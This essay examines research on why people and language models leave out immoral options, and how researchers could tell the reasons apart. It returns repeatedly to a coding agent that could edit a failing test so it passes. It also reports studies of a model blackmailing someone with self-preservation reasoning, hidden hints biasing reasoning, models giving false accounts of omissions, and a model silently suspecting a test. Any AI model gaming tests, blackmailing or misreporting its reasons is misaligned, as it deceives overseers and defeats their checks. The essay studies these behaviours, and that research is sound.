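Phillips and Knobe argue in *The psychological representation of modality* that rarity can't fully explain why people treat immoral actions as impossible, partly from evidence about children. They describe a study by Phillips and Bloom in which adults judged every immoral event to be much likelier than the improbable event paired with it. For example, they thought a boy was more likely to lie to his father to get out of school than his father was to take him to a park all day instead. Yet children said more often that the immoral events would need magic than that the improbable ones would. Only adults rated the likelihoods, so the children may have seen them differently, but children presumably know that other children lie.

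Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, tested 80 children aged 3 to 10 and 101 adults with eight illustrated stories. In one, Henry wants some candy in a grocery store, but his mother won't buy it. He might throw his hat in the air and see it turn into the candy (impossible), or take the candy without paying (immoral). An interviewer asked whether each event could happen in real life. The researchers asked another 74 children and 78 adults whether each event would take magic. The table gives the percentage of events that people treated as possible, by saying either that they could happen or that they wouldn't take magic. The younger children in the table were under six.

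| Kind of event | Could happen: younger children | Could happen: adults | No magic needed: younger children | No magic needed: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 31% | 2% | 43% | 1% |
| Improbable | 53% | 83% | 72% | 69% |
| Unconventional | 56% | 97% | 76% | 95% |
| Immoral | 53% | 96% | 75% | 96% |

The younger children said that about half of the immoral events could not happen. Children aged six to ten answered much as adults did, accepting 89% of the immoral events as possible. Shtulman and Phillips conclude that children have to learn to distinguish what could happen from what should. On this view, adults in a hurry fall back on a way of thinking that they otherwise correct.

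The two questions gave quite different results, however. Younger children denied that 47% of the immoral events could happen, but a separate group of just 28 thought that only 25% would take magic. Shtulman and Phillips added the magic question because young children might take "could that happen?" to mean "is that plausible?", and the lower figure suggests that some of them did. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* gives further reasons not to take such denials at face value. Children aged six to eight report trouble picturing impossible events but not improbable ones, even though children often deny that improbable events can happen.

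In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the timed experiment with adults as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected the data. They found the original effect again. When they compared acts such as killing a person and torturing a child, they also found that the effect depended on how immoral the action was. Phillips and Knobe's theory can accommodate this, because in its more exact form people rank possibilities rather than just sorting them into two groups.

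Watkins and Brandt chose war because it changes what is permissible, allowing soldiers to kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If hurried answers depended on what is permissible in the circumstances, they should have shifted to match the wartime setting, but the setting did not affect them as the researchers expected. People in a hurry may be relying on a general sense of how bad killing is, which, like a cached value, does not reflect the present situation. This is only one interpretation of an unexpected result, and it would need its own test.

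### Judging an action impossible and never thinking of it

Participants in the timed experiments read about sneaking onto a bus and quickly judged it "impossible". Because they were judging an option they had been given, their answers can't show that it would never have occurred to them. This is the most serious objection to using these experiments as evidence about option generation.

*If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes some vegans who don't think of eating animal products when they choose what to eat. Other people might consider a steak and then reject it on moral grounds. If an experimenter gave both a second and a half to say whether they could eat the steak, both might answer "impossible", and the experimenter couldn't tell which of them would have thought of eating it at dinner.

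The wording of the question adds to the difficulty because, as Phillips and Knobe point out, English speakers use "can't" for physical laws (particles can't go faster than light), for probabilities (nobody can complete a career in research without a few mistakes) and for morality ("You can't keep treating her that way"). A participant who quickly denies that Josh could sneak onto a bus may mean only that he mustn't, in which case the experiment would have measured how people interpret a word under time pressure.

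Phillips and Knobe think a theory from linguistics explains the shared word. On this theory, people in any given situation consider only a limited set of possibilities, called the *domain*, and "John can do that" means roughly that John does it in at least one of them. Physical law, probability and morality together determine which possibilities are in the domain. A driver in the same predicament as Josh might consider stealing someone else's car but label it "morally bad", or she might treat it as outside the domain, as she would levitating. Phillips and Knobe think that people can do both, and that the second is needed to explain why wrongness and physical impossibility so often have the same effect on people's judgments.

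They do not make clear whether people ever generate an option that falls outside the domain. They write that people "simply ignore" such possibilities, which suggests that the driver never generates the option of stealing a car. But they also write that people can represent a possibility as falling outside the domain, and a driver who does that has thought of the theft in some form and dismissed it. The results of the timed experiments are consistent with both interpretations.

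Children give us a reason to doubt that people fail to think of the acts they call impossible. Shtulman and Phillips note that young children call acts impossible that they have very likely committed, such as lying to a parent or taking something from a classmate. They suspect that children don't see their own behavior as immoral, or see it as less immoral than other people's. Whatever the explanation, a child who has lied to get out of tidying her room did think of lying, even if she tells an interviewer that another child couldn't do it.

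### Options people produce for themselves

Better evidence would come from people who have to think of the options themselves. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) gave 477 people descriptions of everyday and unusual predicaments. In one, the participant's partner has fallen ill and needs an expensive medication that insurance doesn't cover and they can't afford. Participants wrote down six or eight things they could do, one after another.

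The options people wrote first tended to be better than the later ones. In the second of the three experiments, participants went back and rated how good each of their options was, and the average rating fell with almost every step down the list. The correlation between rating and position had a magnitude of 0.99, but it is based on only six averages and measures how regular the decline was, not how steep. In the third experiment, people rated how rational, moral, normal and probable their options were. Rationality declined with similar regularity. Srinivasan and colleagues report "similar patterns" for the other three ratings, but only in a footnote.

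People's first ideas were also more alike than their later ones. One person, asked about a friend whose arm is trapped in a crevice on a hike, wrote "cut her arm off" first, followed by "hunker down", "do nothing", "ask friends for help" and "daydream". A drastic option can therefore come first, though cutting off an arm is not obviously immoral if the friend would otherwise die.

If the footnote is right, morally better options come to mind earlier when nobody has listed any. This supports the idea that an option's inclusion probability falls as it gets morally worse. It also matters in practice, because someone who acts on one of her first ideas will seldom reach the bad ones. But it doesn't show that immoral options never come to mind. Srinivasan and colleagues don't report, for instance, how many people proposed stealing the medication. They also asked what people "could" do, so participants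 may have thought of theft and left it out because it didn't seem to count, or because they didn't want to admit it to a researcher.

Phillips and Knobe note in their review that when people imagine how past events might have gone differently, they also tend to imagine typical events and morally good ones. A traveller who misses her flight because of a traffic jam will think about what would have happened without the jam, and will rarely imagine that a surprise ice storm had delayed the plane. People come up with these alternatives themselves, but they aren't generating options, because the events are already over.

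### Feeling that there was no choice

Kouchaki, Smith and Savani (2018), in *Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice?*, studied the problem by looking at how deciding feels to people. They begin with Muhammed Chohan, who saw a thief smash a car window, slap the woman inside and run off with her bag. Chohan jumped out of his own car and chased the thief. He said afterwards, "I had no choice but to help," although he could have stayed where he was.

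In the first of their eight studies (2,217 participants in total), 200 Americans made four decisions. They advised a friend about an abortion, accepted or declined an offer of marijuana, voted on a ban on firearms, and either recycled a stack of junk mail or threw it in the trash. They rated how much they saw each issue as a moral one, on a five-point scale, and how much choice they felt they had, on a seven-point scale. For each additional point on the morality scale, the choice rating was about a third of a point lower. This correlation could have other causes, so in a later study the researchers described the same options as moral matters to some people and as non-moral matters to others.

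One of the eight studies measured attention and found that people choosing between morally relevant options on a computer screen spent less time looking at the one they went on to reject. Kouchaki and colleagues take this to suggest that people who see a morally correct option are less likely to even consider the immoral one a real alternative.

This is better evidence than a verdict of "impossible" because it concerns what people did while deciding, not how they understood a word. But the experimenters again supplied both options, so the result shows only that people can cut short their evaluation when one option is wrong. It doesn't show that they would have failed to think of that option. People with firm views on a subject may also have decided long before the experiment, and would have little reason to study the alternative.

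The sense of having no choice may even count against the idea that the alternative was missing. After moral decisions, participants in Western cultures went on to choose more variety in an unrelated task, which Kouchaki and colleagues interpret as a way of reasserting their freedom. If the researchers are right, these people felt constrained, and it is hard to feel constrained by the lack of an option one has never thought of. Chohan's remark makes most sense if staying in the car did cross his mind and he felt unable to do it. (It may also be the sort of thing that modest people say to reporters.)

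### Imagining excuses and foreseeing crimes

People seem able to imagine immoral actions in detail, which suggests that these actions aren't hard to think about. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine alternatives to reality, concludes that moral imagination can bring "immediate change" to moral judgments, so that even completely unacceptable actions can come to seem neutral. For example, a person who is told that someone has taken a stranger's car can think of a reason that would justify it, such as a passenger who is bleeding to death.

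This shows that people can easily override the default once someone has mentioned the act. That is a problem for any theory on which people can represent immoral actions only with long effort. It is less of a problem for the claim that such actions seldom come to mind unprompted, because the person imagining an excuse for the theft didn't have to think of the theft first.

People also have to anticipate what others might do to them. The traveller who leaves her broken-down car by the road will probably lock it because she thinks a stranger might steal it, but that doesn't make stealing a car one of her own options. Cushman and Phillips suggest that people may switch between two systems for thinking about possibilities. According to Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips said that people use a system constrained by morality to govern their own actions and to think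 about those of people close to them. The other system has no such constraint, because "it would be a terrible idea to never consider the possibility" of something bad happening to oneself.

The suggestion would explain how the same person can fail to think of stealing a car and yet remember to lock her own. But it does not fit well with the experiments that prompted it. Josh and Emily are strangers to the participants, so the unconstrained system should be at work, yet hurried participants called their immoral actions impossible. Participants may have put themselves in Josh's place, as readers of stories tend to do. Research cited by Shtulman and Phillips also counts against the suggestion, because it found that young children expected other people to follow moral norms more faithfully than they would themselves.

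Researchers could test this directly by describing the breakdown to two groups without listing any actions. One group would write down what they themselves might do to reach the airport, and the other would write down what an unscrupulous stranger in the same position might do. If car theft came early in the second group's lists and hardly ever appeared in the first group's, this would show that people can readily think of stealing a car but don't think of it as an option for themselves.

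## Four reasons an option can be missing, and how to tell them apart

Researchers can also ask a language model to generate its own options, and they can repeat the question thousands of times without the model remembering earlier rounds. They still have to work out why it leaves some options out. Suppose a model is working as a coding agent on a program that calculates shipping costs. An automatic test fails because it expects 12.50 and the program returns 12.49. The agent could correct the rounding in the program. It could also edit the test to expect 12.49, which would make the test pass but leave the error in place.

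The agent's reasoning trace discusses the rounding, and the agent then fixes it. The trace contains nothing about editing the test. Even if the reader has the whole trace and not a summary, there are at least four possible explanations:

1. The agent never generated the option. It knows that people can edit tests, but nothing in its computation represented editing this one as something it could do.
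2. The agent represented the option internally and dropped it. The idea of changing 12.50 to 12.49 was briefly active, but the agent never compared it with fixing the program.
3. The agent weighed the option but didn't write about it. It compared the two repairs internally, and the comparison affected what it did.
4. The agent lacked the knowledge to think of it. Perhaps the expected value sits in a separate file that the agent doesn't know exists.

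An agent might fail to generate an option because of silent filtering, but also because the option is rare. If programmers hardly ever edited tests, an agent might not think of editing them, even if doing so were harmless.

Philosophers have similarly distinguished options people rule out from options they can't imagine. *Options as mentalia*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, adds a judgment of feasibility to Kalis and colleagues' definition. It defines options as mental representations of courses of behavior that agents "take to be feasible for themselves".

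An option can then be missing for two reasons. One person can imagine becoming a doctor but doesn't see it as feasible for someone like her, while another doesn't know enough to imagine it. Similarly, one agent might represent editing the test but believe the file is locked, while another doesn't know about the file. The abstract predicts that if an agent can represent an action but doesn't have it as an option, the agent must have judged it infeasible. This seems too strong, because the stranded traveller whose car stopped beside a row of hire bicycles hasn't judged cycling infeasible. She can imagine it and, if anyone suggested it, would agree that she could do it, but it hasn't occurred to her.

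### What "coming to mind" could mean for a model

A language model gives almost every continuation some probability, so a probability above zero can't be enough to count an option as having come to mind. But if we counted only the options a model writes down, two of the four explanations would be impossible by definition, because they require the model to consider an option without writing it down.

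A more useful, intermediate standard is that the model has an internal representation of the option that is active on this occasion and can influence what it writes or does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Anthropic researchers, proposes something similar. It compares part of a model's internal activity to the thoughts that people can put into words and reason with. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers built a tool that identifies the concepts a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) are "poised to verbalize". The tool measures an activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts.

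A model can therefore have a concept available without ever writing it down. But having the concept available is not enough to make it an option. An agent editing code to pass a test will probably have "edit" and "test" active whether or not it represents editing *the test* as something it could do.

This standard also separates an option's inclusion probability from the probability of any particular word. The agent might write "edit the test", "update the expected value" or "loosen the check", so the chance that a trace mentions the option is the total probability of all the traces that mention it in some form. Call this chance w. If q is the inclusion probability, and r is the chance that the agent writes about the option once it has generated it, then

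w = q × r

Counting traces measures w but not q. If w is 1%, the agent might think of editing the test in 1% of its attempts and always write it down, or it might think of doing so in half of its attempts and write it down in 2% of those.

Even w depends on how the program draws tokens. Suppose that "edit" has a probability of 1% at some point in the trace and the only alternative has 99%. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) sampled their models at a "temperature" of 0.7, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. This would cut the 1% to about 0.14%. They also had the program draw only from the most probable tokens that together reach 95%, which would cut it to zero. So an option may never appear because of the sampling settings, even though the model gives it some probability.

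### How many silent traces are enough

Suppose for simplicity that the agent writes down every option it generates, so that r is 1 and w equals q. The chance that an option is missing from one attempt is 1 − q. If k attempts are independent, the chance that it is missing from all of them is (1 − q) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

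With q = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So if an agent thinks of editing the test in one out of every hundred attempts on average, there is about a 37% chance that it won't mention the option in any of 100 attempts.

A researcher usually has the opposite problem. She has read n traces, none of which mentions the option, and wants to know how large q could still be. By convention, she looks for the value of q at which such a silence would occur only 5% of the time:

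(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 traces in which the option never appears, its inclusion probability could still be about 1%.

| Traces without the option | Largest plausible q | Expected appearances in a million runs at that q |
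|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true probability may be far lower or even zero. But they show why a small evaluation can't rule out something that will happen regularly once many people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each of many prompts is to produce a behavior, then extrapolates to the riskiest prompts in a much larger set. When the method used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

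An agent's chance of considering an option varies a great deal between prompts, so repeated runs of one prompt can be misleading. Suppose that, out of a hundred coding tasks, the agent always considers editing the test in one and never does in the other 99. The average inclusion probability is 1%. If each run had an independent 1% chance of including the option, a researcher would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in a hundred runs. But if she picks one task at random and runs it a hundred times, her chance is only 1%. Three hundred traces from a single task, none of which mention the option, therefore reveal little about the agent's behavior on other tasks.

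### What each test should find

Researchers have at least five ways to investigate a missing option. If nothing interfered with them, one would expect roughly these results:

| Test | Never generated | Represented, then dropped | Weighed, not written | Lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample many traces | Appears at rate q | May appear occasionally | May never appear | Never appears |
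| Ask what the agent could do | On the list | On the list | On the list, unless the agent withholds it | Not on the list |
| Supply the option | Agent weighs it for the first time | Agent weighs it for the first time | Agent usually decides as before | Agent learns something new |
| Compare with the base model | Base model may mention it more | Base model may mention it more | Base model may mention it more | Base model doesn't mention it either |
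| Examine activations | No sign of it | Present, but doesn't affect the choice | Present, and affects the choice | No sign of it |

In practice, each of these tests can mislead.

### Sampling the trace again

The simplest check is to run the same prompt many times. Researchers can also keep the beginning of a trace, delete the rest and have the model continue from there repeatedly. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes this second method as the standard counterfactual tool for interpreting written reasoning. It can show when an option becomes likely. For example, the agent might never propose editing the test at the start, but often propose it after its second repair has failed.

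A small difference in wording can strongly affect a model's answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) resampled at every token of GPT-3.5's answers and found single tokens after which the model's confidence in a final answer suddenly went from low to high. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) estimated the probabilities of competing answers at several points in each trace and found that traces can reach the same ending in quite different ways, so a single trace shows only one of the possible routes.

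Macar and colleagues used resampling to study a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations for each sentence. Deleting a sentence often didn't remove the idea, because the model wrote something similar later on, so they counted how many interventions it took before the idea stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and their absence hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Statements that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. An option that is absent at one point may also come up later, so a fair test has to let the model finish.

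If editing the test appears in 4 of 1,000 traces, the agent knows enough to think of it, but the researcher still can't tell why the option is missing from the other 996. If it appears in none of the 1,000, all four explanations remain possible.

Resampling can also detect the influence of something missing from the model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each chose a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of that trace, and let it continue 100 times. The more of the old trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had apparently biased many small steps in the reasoning.

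A researcher could adapt this idea to the failing test by comparing traces from an agent that can edit the test file with traces from one that finds it locked. If the two sets differed even though neither mentioned editing the test, being able to edit it would seem to have influenced the reasoning. But finding the file locked might itself draw the agent's attention to it, so a difference wouldn't prove that the agent had weighed the edit.

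### Asking the agent

A researcher can ask the agent first what it could do about the failing test and then what it should do. An agent that lists the edit but recommends the repair knows about the edit and rejects it when comparing the two. Because the agent's first answer supplies the options for its second, the researcher can also ask only the "should" question in a fresh conversation to see whether listing the options changed the recommendation.

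The weakness is that asking for possibilities encourages the agent to search more widely than it would on the job, so its list may include options it didn't generate when it fixed the program. An omission is also hard to interpret, because the agent may take "could" to mean "could acceptably", as people sometimes do, or training may have taught it not to suggest such things. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) sets out to find strategies that models already have but don't reliably express under ordinary sampling, and an agent that omits an option may likewise know about it.

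Psychologists asked people which foods had come to mind, but an agent asked afterwards whether it had considered editing the test could invent its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Einstein appeared in over 99% of the ordinary answers. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace, telling it to leave Einstein out. Some of the inserted reasons were extreme, such as a hatred of humans, and others sounded plausible, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups.

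Across 50 questions and three models, the expected item appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often after the insertion, depending on the model and the type of reason. When the item was missing, the researchers asked the models why. Their answers cited the extreme reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, and otherwise gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. They cited the plausible reason more often, in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases for the three models.

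Hao and colleagues could check the models' explanations against the real cause because they had planted it themselves. When an option is missing for natural reasons, there is no known cause to check against, and the trace may not contain a sentence that the model could use to explain the omission. So a model's account of why it didn't edit the test is weak evidence, even when the account is sensible.

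### Supplying the missing option

The researcher could instead mention the edit in the prompt, for example by adding "You could correct the program, ask the user or edit the test." If the agent now edits the test, it probably hadn't weighed and rejected that option before, since it would presumably have rejected it again. More likely, it hadn't generated the option or didn't know about it.

If the agent still fixes the program, the result is less informative, because the agent may have silently rejected the edit the first time or may not have thought of it until someone mentioned it.

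The main difficulty is that mentioning an option also communicates something about it. An agent that reads "you could edit the test" may infer that the user would welcome or at least allow this. Or it may suspect a trap and avoid an action it would otherwise have taken. A warning not to edit the test also supplies the option, along with a reason to reject it.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a suggestion can affect an agent's choice. The agent moved through a small grid in search of a key and a door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence claiming that its second-favourite move was correct, and made it choose at once. When the agent had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 95%, it still switched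 in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Because the added sentence recommended a move rather than just mentioning it, a neutral list of options might have less influence.

Macar and colleagues found that some insertions had much less effect. In the blackmail scenario, adding handwritten sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns or alternative options hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when they resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the desired meaning, and blackmail sometimes stopped altogether. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding reasoning badly, and the model ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them.

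The results may differ partly because Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate choice, whereas Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning and recover. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models Hao and colleagues studied also continued reasoning after the insertion and still left Einstein out. An explicit instruction to omit a name from a list may also be easier to act on than a general doubt about blackmail.

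For the failing test, a researcher could therefore wait until the agent brings up editing the test on its own, then measure how often it makes the edit. This avoids prompting the idea but creates a selection problem, because the agent may think of the edit mainly when the program is hardest to repair. If she suggests the edit herself, she can at least vary the wording and include equally odd but harmless options for comparison. If the agent takes up anything she mentions, its choice of the edit is little evidence of why the edit was missing.

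### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Post-training may have made the agent less likely to mention editing tests. If developers have kept the base model, they can give it the same problem and count how often its continuations include the edit. Suppose the edit appears in 5% of the base model's continuations and 0.01% of the post-trained agent's. Lack of knowledge is then an unlikely explanation, unless post-training erased what the base model knew. The comparison also gives some reason to think that post-training made the option less likely to appear.

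But the training could have lowered either factor in w = q × r. The agent may have stopped generating the option, or it may still generate it but have learned not to write it down. Either change would give the same two percentages.

The two models also do different tasks. A base model continues a document, which might be a forum post by a lazy programmer or a warning about what lazy programmers do, whereas the post-trained model writes as an agent with a task to complete. When the base model writes "just change the expected value", it may be predicting what someone else would write, much as a person can name murder as a crime without considering committing it. Researchers can make the prompts more alike by having the base model continue a transcript of an agent at work, but it may still predict an agent whose character differs from the post-trained model's. Post-training also makes models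 better at programming, so the post-trained model may mention the edit less often because it finds the real error sooner.

### Looking for options the model doesn't write down

The four tests so far rely on what the model writes or does. To learn whether an agent represented the option of editing the test and then dropped that option, researchers must examine the model's activations. The clearest demonstration that this can work concerns poetry.

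In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write such a line. It could improvise word by word and find a rhyme when it reaches the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. The Anthropic researchers looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

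The team then tested those features by changing them. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally with "habit". When they added a feature for another word, such as "green", in tests on 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the couplet studied in detail, the intervention worked only at the line break. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

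The model represented "habit" as a candidate but didn't write it. This is the closest parallel to an agent that represents editing the test and then drops the idea. But "habit" is a word rather than a course of action, and the only reason not to write it was that another word fitted better.

Later studies disagree about how common such planning is. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of the planned word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) succeeded consistently, and suppressing the features for the planned word made them choose "an" less often.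 In couplets, even the large Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned the line around it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence that 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters, plan rhymes without writing the plan out. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B causally relied on it. A model therefore doesn't always use the information that researchers can read from its activations.

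Reading an option that the model *didn't* choose is even harder. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that models' activations retained information about correct continuations the models hadn't produced, for instance in path-finding tasks. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes how easily such a search can go wrong. A model chose between two branches in a small symbolic maze, and Sion tried to read the rejected branch from its activations with a *probe*, a small program trained to extract such information. Sion first planned to identify where the rejected branch ended. But in all 300 trial mazes, this was the place with the smallest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded even if the model didn't represent any path.

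Sion switched to a state in the middle of the rejected branch. The probe had to identify this state in two related mazes, and it got both right in 2% of 293 pairs. A simple comparison method that used only features of the text and the model's choice got both right in 19.5%. In a later experiment with better controls, the probe was right 52.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference could easily be chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the model had no representation of the rejected branch, because the results show only that this probe didn't find one. Similarly, an agent may have represented the option of editing the test even if its activations show no sign of it.

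Newer methods translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 on the same couplet, and the description included a plan to end with "rabbit". They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made related changes elsewhere in the description, and converted the difference between the two descriptions into a change in the model's activations. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

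The method has also picked up content that a model doesn't write. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, though it never wrote this down, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A suspicion is not an option, but the same method might find "change the expected value" in an agent whose trace doesn't mention it. The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details that aren't in the text, so researchers need other evidence before relying on them. They also take too much computation to produce for every token of a long trace.

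Even a correct description wouldn't show whether the agent had weighed the edit or only represented it. Timing suggests that models can do some of their deciding outside the text. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their agent at many points in its trace and forced it to choose. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the agent also announced its decision in writing, the preference almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. The trace still influenced the choice, as their inserted sentences showed.

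To find out whether the agent weighed the edit, a researcher would have to suppress the agent's representation of it and see whether the agent's behavior changed. A change would suggest that the option had played a part in the decision, but a lack of change would be ambiguous. Okcu and colleagues could tell from their agent's activations how decided it was, but altering those activations to push it towards a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random alteration. They point out that the agent might still have been using the information and their intervention might have missed it. Similarly, an agent that seems to have dropped the idea of editing the test may have weighed it in a part of the network that the researcher didn't alter.

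## Whether a language model's first answers lean toward the ideal

It is hard to measure how far a coding agent's proposals lean toward good conduct, because actions have no common scale. Numbers can be compared on a single scale, so Bear and colleagues could show that the first number people think of tends to lie between the average and the ideal. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kind of test in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*.

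Researchers asked a model three questions about each quantity, in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence another. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and "the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day". The answer to the last question is called the *sample*. That question doesn't specify which person, so the model has to choose a value itself.

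If A is the model's average, I its ideal and S its sample, the shift toward the ideal is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The last term is +1 when the average is above the ideal and −1 when it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing α by the distance between A and I puts all quantities on one scale, with 0 at the average and 1 at the ideal.

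GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours of television, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. So α is 0.11, and 0.11 ÷ 1.51 is about 0.07, meaning that the sample had moved 7% of the way to the ideal. The people in the earlier study moved 29% of the way. For weekly hours of exercise, GPT-4's average was 7.45, its ideal 8.40 and its sample 4.55. Here α is −2.90, because the sample moved away from the ideal. (These figures come from an appendix, where the wording of the questions is slightly different.)

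### An invented hobby

A model's training data includes a great deal about television, so Sivaprasad and colleagues also invented a hobby called "glubbing", based on the "flubbing" in the human experiment. As in that experiment, the prompt listed amounts for 100 people, each with a grade beside it. The amounts here were in hours, with a mean of about 45. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible and high numbers had the best grades. In another, doctors warned of serious health risks and low numbers had the best grades. In a control version, numbers near the mean had the best grades. The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number, and separately to state the average, a hundred times for each version.

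| Numbers with the best grades | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's sample |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 got the average right every time, so the shifts don't come from misreading the list. The shifts disappeared when the researchers removed the grades or assigned them at random. They remained when the researchers replaced "glubbing" with ten other invented words, or asked for the number in ten different ways. Even when the prompt told GPT-4 not to pick higher numbers than were likely, its samples averaged 46.98, compared with an average of 44.52.

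GPT-4's downward shift was almost five times as large as its upward one. In the flubbing experiment, people's first numbers were about 7 minutes below their estimated average when flubbing was unhealthy and 11 minutes above it when flubbing was healthy. GPT-4 shifted in the same directions as people, but its larger shift was downward while theirs was upward, perhaps because a medical warning influences it more than a recommendation does.

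GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B behaved much like GPT-4, but Mixtral-8x7B differed. When high numbers were good, its samples rose to an average of 54.17, a much larger shift than GPT-4's. When low numbers were good, its samples averaged 46.86, significantly higher than the 45.17 it gave as the average. The paper's table marks this result as significant, but the theory predicts a shift in the opposite direction.

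The glubbing experiment is good evidence that some models' samples depend on an option's value as well as its frequency. But the prompt placed the grades next to the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that models apply ideals of their own to questions that don't mention any.

### Five hundred familiar quantities

To test that, Sivaprasad and colleagues used 500 real quantities from ten domains, such as how many sugary drinks a person consumes in a week and how many trees someone plants in a year. They asked GPT-4 each question ten times and averaged the answers. The prompts failed for 10 quantities, and the average equalled the ideal for another 46. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the remaining 444, or 68%. If both sides were equally likely, about 222 would be expected, and the probability of an excess this large would be about 5 in a quadrillion.

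They tested 15 models, including the base and post-trained versions of five Llama models. The table gives the share of quantities for which the sample fell on the ideal side.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Post-training raised the share in every pair, and larger models had higher shares within each generation. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the influence of ideals seems to grow with model size. The pattern is weaker across families. GPT-4, presumably far larger than any of these models, scored 68%, lower than the smallest post-trained Llama-3 model. The share also reflects only the direction of each shift, so if larger models answer more consistently, a lean of the same size would show up in more quantities.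 All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

Taking 50% as the result expected by chance is also a problem. Most people get no parking tickets in a year and a few get several, so a typical person gets fewer than the average. A model that described a typical person would therefore answer below the average. The ideal number is also below the average, so the test would count this answer as a pull toward the ideal, even if value had no effect on it.

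### A habit of answering "three"

A more serious weakness shows up in the paper's appendix, which gives GPT-4's answers for 36 quantities from the human study. An early draft relied on this test, in which the sample fell on the ideal side for 24 of the 36 (p = 0.033). Some of the samples are absurd:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 |
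| Dollars a person cheats on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144.10 | 30 | 3.05 |
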